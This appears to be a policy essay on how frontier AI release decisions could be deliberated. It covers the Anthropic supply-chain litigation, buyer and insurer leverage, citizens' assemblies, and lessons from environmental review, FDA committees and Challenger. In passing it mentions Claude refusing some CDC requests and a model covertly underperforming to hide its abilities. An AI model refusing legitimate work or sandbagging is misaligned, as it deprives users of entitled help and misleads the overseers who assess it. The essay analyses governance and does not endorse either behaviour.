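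On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

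Both rulings remain in effect. Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans, while the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

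If the D.C. ruling stands, it could discourage careful reviews. A company's review group might decide that a model is safe to sell only if the company trains it to refuse certain requests, and the Pentagon could then cite that training as a reason to exclude the company. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that developers may avoid any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. The risk extends beyond safeguards about weapons, since the government's lawyers also relied on an incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. court cited past refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

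The case also shows how a duty to deliberate can fail. Both statutes require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth announced his decision on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo dated 2 March. Lin found nothing in the record describing which milder measures the department had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had skipped required procedures before acting, but called the error harmless. A company that had already decided to launch a model could likewise treat a deliberation clause as a formality, unless the contract made a missing review grounds for rejecting the product.

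### How much power buyers have

Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though doing so put the contract at risk. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. Civilian agencies have even less leverage. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered the government their products for a dollar, so an agency has little payment to withhold.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company estimated that the bans together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 corporate customers told it they were worried about the designation. But much of that pressure came from the ban on unrelated business, which Lin ruled Hegseth had no authority to impose. A government that wants to demand safety reviews lawfully would have much less power than the Pentagon tried to use. It could gain some more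 power by persuading states, hospitals and banks to adopt the same clause.

Agencies often buy a model from a reseller, such as a cloud company, or as part of a larger product. Vought accepts that an agency may then learn only as much as the developer is willing to share. Because a reseller can't honestly attest to a meeting it didn't attend, the agency could require a signed statement from the developer and refuse to buy the model from anyone without one. This wouldn't work for models that agencies download under a free open-source licence, since there may be no seller to sign anything, and M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to apply its conditions to such models.

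A buyer also needs to be able to refuse a model. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at cybersecurity. Officials who wouldn't give up a useful model from a company they had called a national security threat are unlikely to give one up because its review record is thin.

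Hegseth had more suppliers to choose from when he wanted fewer restrictions. He told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns. A buyer will usually find it easier to get a supplier to drop a restriction than to lengthen its review, because dropping a restriction can win the supplier more business and a longer review takes time.

### Insurers

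Insurers have a financial reason to ask how a company reviews its models, since they pay some of the cost when a model causes harm. Many have instead tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

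A blanket insurance exclusion for AI does little to encourage safety reviews because it treats careful and careless companies alike. It also mostly affects businesses that use AI, which might respond by asking developers to cover their losses or prove that a model is safe. But a small firm is unlikely to get either from OpenAI.

A few insurers do make cover depend on a company's controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents and uses audits against it to decide whom to insure and at what price. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, obtained cover for its agents this way in February 2026. This approach is promising for a deliberation requirement because an insurer could charge more to a company that can't produce a record of its review. So far, though, this insurance covers products built on AI models and not a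 frontier developer's decision to release the underlying model.

Frontier developers may not be able to buy enough insurance for insurers' conditions to matter. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Under the state laws, a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage. A company that has to bear most of a disaster's cost itself has less reason to accept an insurer's conditions, and it can go without the insurance if it dislikes them. A legislature could make cover compulsory, but then the approach would need a new statute after all.

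### Investors

Anthropic's stock market listing gives investors a legal right they didn't have before. If a prospectus contains a false statement about something important, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A company that tells investors a committee reviews every model could therefore be sued if that isn't true. As with consumer law, a vague description carries less risk.

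Shareholders of listed companies can also put proposals to a vote, though even a successful proposal is usually only advice to the board. In 2025, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed reports on AI-driven advertising and on the use of data in AI. Neither proposal was about how the company decides to release a model. Both failed, which was predictable because Alphabet's founders control about half of the votes.

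Federal rules let shareholders submit a proposal only after holding $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, so someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 can't submit one until November 2027. Even then, the founders' votes would make a proposal hard to pass. Companies have also been able to leave proposals off the ballot more easily since November 2025, when Securities and Exchange Commission staff stopped reviewing most of their requests to do so for that proxy season.

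Some investors want developers to keep their safeguards even when they lose business as a result. Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation were among those that supported Anthropic in the D.C. case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They are small compared with the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November. A large investor has the most influence before it invests, when it could make a deliberation clause part of the deal. But if several investors are competing for shares in a popular company, the one that asks for the clause may lose the chance to invest.

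## The case for including the public in the deliberation

Customers, insurers and investors can put pressure on a developer because it wants their money, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no such leverage. Supporters of public participation want ordinary people to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

Experts can estimate how often a model's safeguards fail, or how much the model would help someone build a weapon. But whether faster medical research is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster depends on how much people value the research and fear the disaster. Testing can't settle that, and an engineer has no more authority on it than a nurse or a farmer.

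*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right that the trade is worth making, since most people accept some road deaths in return for cars, but his expertise in AI doesn't settle the question.

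Developers seem to have rarely asked the public how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they consult the public or regulators on this question. It gave Google DeepMind's framework 10% on that criterion and found no evidence that the company had consulted the public.

The public's representatives could set an acceptable level of risk by law, but California's and New York's laws leave it to each company, and Congress hasn't set one. Opinion polls don't provide one either. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. That's a strong sign of what people want, but it gives a reviewer little help in deciding whether a particular safeguard is good enough.

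### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of ordinary people the time and information to form a considered view. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has documented hundreds of assemblies and similar bodies. The usual steps, which *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes in part, are:

1. The organisers invite a random sample of the population and hold a lottery among those who accept. They adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as sex and social class.
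2. Members read a balanced briefing and question experts who disagree with each other.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups, with a moderator who stops a few people from dominating.
4. They vote on recommendations and explain their reasons.

A deliberative poll starts in much the same way but ends with a survey, which repeats questions that participants answered before the discussion. Researchers often compare their answers with those of a control group that didn't deliberate. A poll is useful for finding out whether informed people would accept a rule that someone else has drafted, but an assembly is better for writing one, because its members can agree on a text.

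Neither method produces a perfect sample. Most people turn down the invitation, and those who accept probably have more free time and more interest in the subject. Paying participants and using the adjusted lottery both help, but they can't correct for every difference.

### Early experiments by AI companies

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to Malkin and Alnemr. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how its models should behave. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a critique of the programme, suggests giving people practical tasks with an AI and asking about their problems and fears instead of general principles. This approach would suit a release review well, because people who have tried a model can often say what worries them without having a theory of AI ethics.

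Anthropic ran its experiment the same year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. It asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, using Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. Researchers reduced the results to 75 principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it used in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that a model trained on the public's version performed as well as the original and was less biased. Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

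Members of the public can write workable rules for a model's behaviour, and a company may adopt some of them. But *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) warns that it didn't address public input into a company's governance decisions, which include whether to release a model, and that its method could distract from work on such input.

Meta paid for larger and more deliberative exercises. In October 2023 it had 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discuss which principles should guide chatbots (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024)). A year later, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should interact with users, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Meta didn't promise to follow the first set of results. It published them so that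 other companies, researchers and governments could benefit, its governance director, Jennifer Broxmeyer, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024).

### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "collective alignment" survey (published August 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers a model should give to a prompt | OpenAI adopted some changes to its rules for model behaviour and rejected or postponed others |
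| Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law (October 2025) | 202 people across the country and 52 in Colorado | Rules for algorithms that make decisions about people | Researchers compared the results with control groups |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland (November 2025) | 40 citizens, plus a survey of 734 residents | AI in general | The assembly made 20 proposals |
| Industry-Wide Forum (November 2025) | 503 people in the United States and India | How people want to use AI agents, and with what safeguards | Six companies received the findings |
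| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience (three sessions over three months) | About 150 people from all 27 EU countries | Strengthening democracy, including questions about AI | The European Commission said the 23 recommendations would inform its work |

None of these exercises governed the release of a model.

OpenAI's survey had the clearest effect on a company's decisions, but its *Collective alignment* (2025) shows that the effect was limited. Participants agreed about 80% of the time with rankings that an AI model had produced by applying OpenAI's existing rules. OpenAI's staff then decided which of the disagreements to act on. They were less likely to accept changes to higher-level rules, especially those that apply across the whole platform, so the public had the least influence where a mistake could matter most. Participants also ranked answers without discussing them with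 each other. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't checked its final proposals with participants and that such an automated process might not be legitimate enough.

Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum, a real deliberation about AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not sponsors. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical and financial tasks, but became more open to it if users had safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. The participants set conditions, much as a careful company does when it releases a model with limits. This is encouraging because a common worry about public participation is that frightened people will just say no. But neither *People Shaping AI* nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*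 names a product that any sponsor changed or delayed as a result.

The public exercises had even less to do with release decisions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says that the Colorado law concerns algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI. The Swiss assembly was a university project, described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European panel also covered social media, education and inequality, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, but that assembly would consider how AI is changing the whole country.

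### How a law could require public participation

A legislature could start by requiring a developer to publish a draft of its safety framework, accept public comments for perhaps 45 days, and answer the main objections in writing before the framework takes effect. American agencies already do something similar when they write regulations, and a court can throw out a regulation if the agency ignored a significant objection. California's SB 53 would be fairly easy to amend this way because it already makes developers publish their frameworks.

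Anyone can comment, but most people who do have a strong interest or a paid lobbyist. Some comments may also be fake. The Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments when it repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A developer should therefore have to answer the arguments in the comments but shouldn't count the comments as votes.

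A more ambitious law would have an assembly set the thresholds that companies must meet before releasing a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on consultations with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, but not with a random sample of the public. An assembly could choose between proposals like these. It could also decide in advance what evidence would justify an emergency halt, since there would be no time to consult anyone during the emergency. American courts are wary of letting private citizens write binding rules, so an agency would probably have to formally adopt the assembly's thresholds.

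British nuclear regulation offers a partial precedent. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into a new power station, regulators published a draft statement of how much risk the public should have to tolerate, which they revised in 1992. The limit for any member of the public was a one in 10,000 chance of death per year from a large industrial plant. Engineers could then assess each plant against that limit. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as precisely, so an assembly would do better to choose conditions that someone can check, such as that outside testers fail to defeat the model's safeguards.

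Lay members could also join the body that reviews each release. American rules on research with human subjects already require a review board of at least five people, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. These members review particular projects, unlike members of an assembly. A lone outsider may defer to the experts. Two or three lay members, chosen by lot for fixed terms and entitled to a written answer to any objection, would be harder to ignore.

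The mildest option is to require the developer to accept each of an assembly's recommendations or explain publicly why not, much as agencies must respond to comments in an environmental review. The company would still make the decision, but outsiders would learn more than they can from the one sentence on who approved GPT-6 Astra. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and its parliament must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation from one of the region's assemblies.

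*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Kevin Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After a three-month briefing, they would serve for two years and choose three model constitutions. Federal contracts could then require developers to train their models on one of the three. Companies, research groups and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for the council to consider.

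Frazier's council would consider a constitution, which governs how a model should behave, so it wouldn't decide whether the model was safe to release. A company might win approval for the constitution it already used and change nothing. But the same council could choose a standard for release reviews, and the government could put that standard in a contract in the same way. The standard would influence developers only to the extent that they wanted those contracts.

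### Thresholds in advance

An assembly can't review every model in time. The European panel took three months, while OpenAI's review of Astra took about four weeks. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political scientist who studies citizens' assemblies, concedes in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the ideal global process, with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, would take a few years, which the world may not have.

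Software might speed up public deliberation by moderating many small groups at once. But *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes only that parts of this approach have worked in carefully designed settings. An AI company would also have a conflict of interest if its product moderated a debate about the company.

The better reply is that the public can set standing thresholds and leave experts to apply them to each model. Suppose an assembly had decided in 2025 that a company could release a model at the Critical level only if:

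- outside testers had found no serious way around its safeguards
- the company could reliably tell when the model was hiding its abilities.

OpenAI would have had a good case that it met the first condition, since the firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had found nothing serious by its criteria. It would have struggled with the second, given its own warning about covert underperformance, and would have had to delay the release or show why that warning didn't apply. The assembly wouldn't have needed to meet in August.

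Under this division of labour, somebody still has to decide what counts as a "serious" way around the safeguards, and for Astra that was OpenAI. Experts who dislike a threshold can interpret it so loosely that it permits almost anything. They should therefore have to explain in writing how they applied it, and the assembly could review a few of those explanations each year. Thresholds will also go out of date. Frazier's plan would let the government's AI testing body recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, and the same rule would work for thresholds.

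Setting thresholds in advance also mostly avoids the problem of secret evidence. Members of an assembly need to understand that a model might help someone make a pathogen, but they don't need to know how to make one. Lay members of a review board would need to know more about the particular model. American jurors can see classified evidence in spy trials without a security clearance, so there is precedent for trusting randomly chosen people with some secrets. A board could still withhold the details of an attack from any member who didn't need them, including experts.

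### Who chooses the question

A sponsor can get convenient answers by choosing the questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback it received. The Industry-Wide Forum asked how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value, which assumes that companies will release them. The answers can help a company design a product, but they don't show whether the company should delay releasing it.

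Kris Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) argues that public participation can ease people's anxiety and increase the adoption of AI. That may be true, but a company that pays for a deliberation to increase adoption has little reason to ask whether it should withhold a model.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written by Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, calls for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence from governments matters because they, like companies, can shape the questions an assembly considers. An administration that wants to beat China, for example, might not ask whether to slow down. But an independent assembly would still need a source of money and legal authority. A country could make an assembly partly independent by funding it through a fee on developers and putting an independent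 commission in charge of the experts and the briefing.

Participants can also help set the agenda. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI surveyed 1,000 Americans, whose answers shaped the agenda of a later online forum, according to a speech by Tang published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office. A law could let an assembly add its own questions, including whether companies should release a certain kind of model at all.

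### When nobody has to listen

Even a well-run assembly can achieve very little if its sponsor is free to ignore it. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. An Irish citizens' assembly had no more legal power than the French one, but when it recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion, the government put the question to a referendum, which passed with 66% of the vote.

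Companies have made no comparable commitment on releases. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique of Anthropic's constitution, points out that the document gives the company the final say. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that principles a company writes alone lack political legitimacy, however sensible they are. Public consultation doesn't provide that legitimacy if the company can adopt only the recommendations it likes.

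A legislature could have an assembly's thresholds take effect unless lawmakers voted them down within, say, 90 days. Critics would fairly object that nobody elected the assembly, which is also Austin's complaint about Altman. A hundred people chosen by lot are more representative than one executive, but voters can't remove them for a bad decision. That's a good reason to let lawmakers overrule the assembly, as long as they have to do it in a public vote.

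## Whether required reviews change decisions

A developer could have a model reviewed by its directors, an outside auditor, a government laboratory and a hundred citizens, and still release it unchanged on the planned date. Supporters of a deliberation requirement expect this to be rare, because people who have to gather evidence and answer objections will sometimes change their minds. Critics expect companies to make the same decisions as before but document them better.

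Nobody has measured whether required reviews change decisions about AI releases. But governments have required reviews of railways, factories, drugs and aircraft for decades, and the results offer some support for both answers.

### What would count as evidence

Supporters of required reviews need to show that reviews changed some decisions. The best evidence would compare similar organisations, some required to conduct reviews and some not. A documented change of mind is weaker evidence, but still useful if somebody recorded the intended decision before the review. Critics need to show that organisations subject to the requirement make much the same choices as others, but take longer and produce more paperwork.

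The number of projects a review blocks is poor evidence of whether it changes decisions. If engineers know that a committee will ask about a weak safeguard, they may fix it before the meeting, and the committee will then approve the model. A committee that approves everything may therefore have changed many decisions or none.

### Environmental review in the United States

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, is probably the best-known duty to think before acting. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement that describes the expected harm and compares alternatives. Under the rules that applied for decades, the agency also published a draft, invited comments and responded to opposing views in the final version. NEPA closely resembles a deliberation requirement because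 the agency still made the decision.

The leading case began in 1978, when a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. It studied 75 animal species. It warned that pollution from traffic and wood stoves on nearby private land would eventually exceed the state's air standards even without the resort, and that a bigger resort would make this worse. The Service approved a resort in principle and told its staff to work with local officials on reducing the harm. Opponents sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm before it could grant a permit.

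The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). An agency has to discuss ways of reducing the harm, but it doesn't have to adopt any of them. The Service could have approved the resort even if it expected the entire local mule deer herd to disappear, as long as it had examined the loss properly. NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An AI law that worked the same way would let a company release a system it believed to be dangerous if it had first described the danger carefully.

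The Court still thought NEPA's procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", because the agency learns about problems before it has committed its resources and because publication gives other people something to object to. For example, the state's game department and several environmental groups had criticised the draft on Sandy Butte. Both reasons are plausible, but the Court had no data on how often agencies changed their plans.

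In *Robertson*, the Court also considered what agencies must do when important facts are missing, a problem that matters a great deal for AI. Regulators had required agencies to analyse the worst case, but dropped that rule in 1986 after critics complained that it drew too much attention to highly speculative harms. Agencies instead had to summarise the credible scientific evidence, including evidence on unlikely but severe effects. The Court accepted the change. A duty to analyse the worst case is easier to defend for frontier models, because the worst case is the main reason to review them, but reviewers would need a way to exclude far-fetched scenarios.

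### What environmental review has cost and changed

There is much better evidence on how long required reviews delay decisions than on whether they change them. The White House office that oversees NEPA found that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Lawsuits can add to that, and according to *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025), they have also widened what agencies feel they must cover, making reviews slower and more expensive. In Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, lawyers who have represented mining interests cite an Alaskan gold mine that opened 17 years late. They presumably chose an extreme case, and fewer than 1% of NEPA reviews involve a full impact statement. But a review that took four and a half years would still outlast the useful life of most AI models.

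A 2014 Government Accountability Office report found that agencies didn't routinely track what their NEPA reviews cost, and that the benefits were mostly difficult to measure. Some officials have credited NEPA with preventing mistakes. In 1992 the energy secretary, James Watkins, told a House committee "thank God for NEPA", because without it his department might have been pushed into choosing the wrong technology for a reactor to supply the nuclear weapons programme. His testimony is fairly good evidence that a review prevented a mistake at least once, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

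The ski resort on Sandy Butte was never built. That may have had little to do with anyone's reasoning, though a supporter of NEPA could count it as a success. The Supreme Court ruled 11 years after the company applied, and a delay that long can stop a good project as easily as a bad one.

The Court returned to the subject in 2025. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway, mainly to carry crude oil, and the federal board that approves new lines had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, compared with fewer than 150, plus appendices, for the Sandy Butte study. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because the board hadn't done enough to examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that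 judges must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases and that the board didn't have to consider the effects of separate projects.

The Supreme Court majority called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). It also complained that opponents of new construction had turned the law into a "blunt and haphazard tool" for stopping or slowing projects, according to Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA*. The Court added that even a flawed statement need not cancel an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

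The *Seven County* ruling should make reviews faster, but an agency that expects judges to defer to it has less reason to take objections seriously. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* points out that environmental plaintiffs have lost all 18 NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided. Any fear agencies had of losing in court must have come from the lower courts, which the Supreme Court told in *Seven County* to be more lenient.

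A deliberation requirement for AI could avoid much of NEPA's delay by setting a firm deadline and letting courts decide only whether the company held the review and answered the written objections. Companies would then have little reason to write thousands of pages in case a judge found that they had missed a topic. But they could also get away with poor answers more easily.

### Laws that make firms plan

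NEPA applies to government agencies, which don't lose sales while they deliberate. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares NEPA with laws that require private firms to plan for the risks they create, and those laws are a closer match for AI companies.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain how they differ from ordinary rules. A government can tell a factory which equipment to use, or it can limit the pollution that leaves the site. Under the third approach, which they call management-based regulation, it makes the factory study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. American meat and poultry plants have worked this way since the late 1990s:

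1. The plant identifies what could contaminate the food at each stage of processing.
2. It finds the points where it can control each hazard, and sets a limit for each point.
3. It monitors those limits, and if a limit is exceeded, it finds the cause and fixes it.
4. It keeps detailed records.
5. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records, and take their own samples.

The plant doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but it can be in violation later if the plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

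Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works relatively well when firms differ from each other and regulators find it hard to measure results. They also argue that managers are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves. Frontier AI meets the second condition, since no inspector can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI should be regulated this way because fixed barriers are unrealistic for it.

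A company can most easily fake a safety plan when nobody can measure the results. An inspector who distrusts a meat plant's records can test the meat, but no comparable test can settle whether a model is safe.

### Whether planning reduced pollution

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides the best statistical evidence that planning duties work. In the 1990s, 14 American states made manufacturers review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear followed just over 31,000 plants across the country and compared those that had to plan with those that didn't.

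The plants that were required to plan cut their total toxic releases more than the other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing production so that it creates less pollution. This is direct evidence that firms respond to a planning duty with more than paperwork.

These findings call for caution because states weren't assigned these laws at random, and the ones that passed them may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The data also came from the plants' own reports, which can be misleading. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) summarises a related paper that shows this in Massachusetts. A plant there had to report a chemical only if it handled more than a certain amount. If it went from just above that amount to just below, its reported releases fell to zero even though its actual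 releases hardly changed. This may account for up to 40% of the decline that Massachusetts plants reported.

That still leaves most of the decline, but it shows the risk of judging a law by what companies choose to report. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also points out that better monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Similarly, if AI companies reported more safety incidents after a new law, they might only have become more honest, as auditors in Gujarat did when somebody checked their work.

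Required planning may also change decisions more at a chemical plant than at an AI company. A plant that finds a way to use less solvent saves money on solvent, so its review can pay for itself. A developer whose review finds a serious danger has to delay the product or sell a weaker version. Bennear's result shows that firms will act on what they learn from a required review, but it gives less reason to think they will when acting is very expensive.

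### Drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss a drug and vote on it, normally in public. The vote doesn't bind the agency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with what the FDA did, 262 (88%) matched. Two earlier studies, covering 1997 to 2006 and 2008 to 2015, found lower rates of agreement, 72% and 78%.

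A difference between positive and negative votes appears over time, but the average does not show it. The later column leaves out votes that a second meeting replaced.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | What the FDA had done a year later | What it had done by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

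The FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had voted against. Many of these approvals came years later, when new evidence may have justified them. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A negative vote might therefore work more like a long delay than a rejection, and safety reviewers often want a delay while a company gathers better evidence.

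None of this proves that the votes changed anything. A drug with poor trial results would probably get a negative vote and a refusal even if neither influenced the other. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the 88%: the advisers persuade the FDA, the advisers predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA organises the committee to get the answer it wants. About half of the voters in a typical meeting are temporary members, so the FDA has some opportunity to choose people likely to agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that the temporary members' majority matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of meetings and the permanent members' majority in 80.7%, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance.

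When the FDA overrides its advisers, it more often does so in favour of the product. Advisers voted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results came in, and the FDA approved both without waiting. All three times it departed from a vote on the safety of an existing drug, it declined to take a precaution the advisers wanted.

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. Cost and the pandemic may explain part of the fall. Still, the law has to specify which AI models need a review, because a developer that could choose which models its outside reviewers saw could follow their advice nearly every time and release its most doubtful models without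 consulting them.

Ignoring advisers does have more consequences when they vote in public. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it. Three of them resigned in protest, and Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, later limited its coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. Because the vote was public, doctors, insurers and journalists knew that the advisers had opposed the approval, and why.

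### The Challenger launch

Safety reviews have also failed badly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they worried that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest previous launch.

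This review had the formal features of a good one. The right experts spoke, opposed the launch, and gave their reasons in writing. But NASA managers attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to confer privately. During the break, four senior Thiokol managers made the decision without the engineers. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then told NASA that it supported the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

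The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who could have stopped the launch didn't know that the engineers had correctly objected to it during the review.

A better record might have helped too. The commission found that seals had shown heat damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. Nobody made this comparison during the teleconference. When evidence is incomplete, the side that has to prove its case usually loses, and the engineers felt that they had to prove the launch was unsafe. NASA would normally have expected a contractor to prove that it was safe.

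The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, thought the managers involved had mostly followed NASA's rules. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights without disaster, and each time NASA had accepted a little more damage as normal. AI companies could make the same mistake. If several models in a row show a worrying behaviour and nothing terrible happens, reviewers may stop treating the behaviour as a reason to delay deployment.

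### The Nimrod safety case

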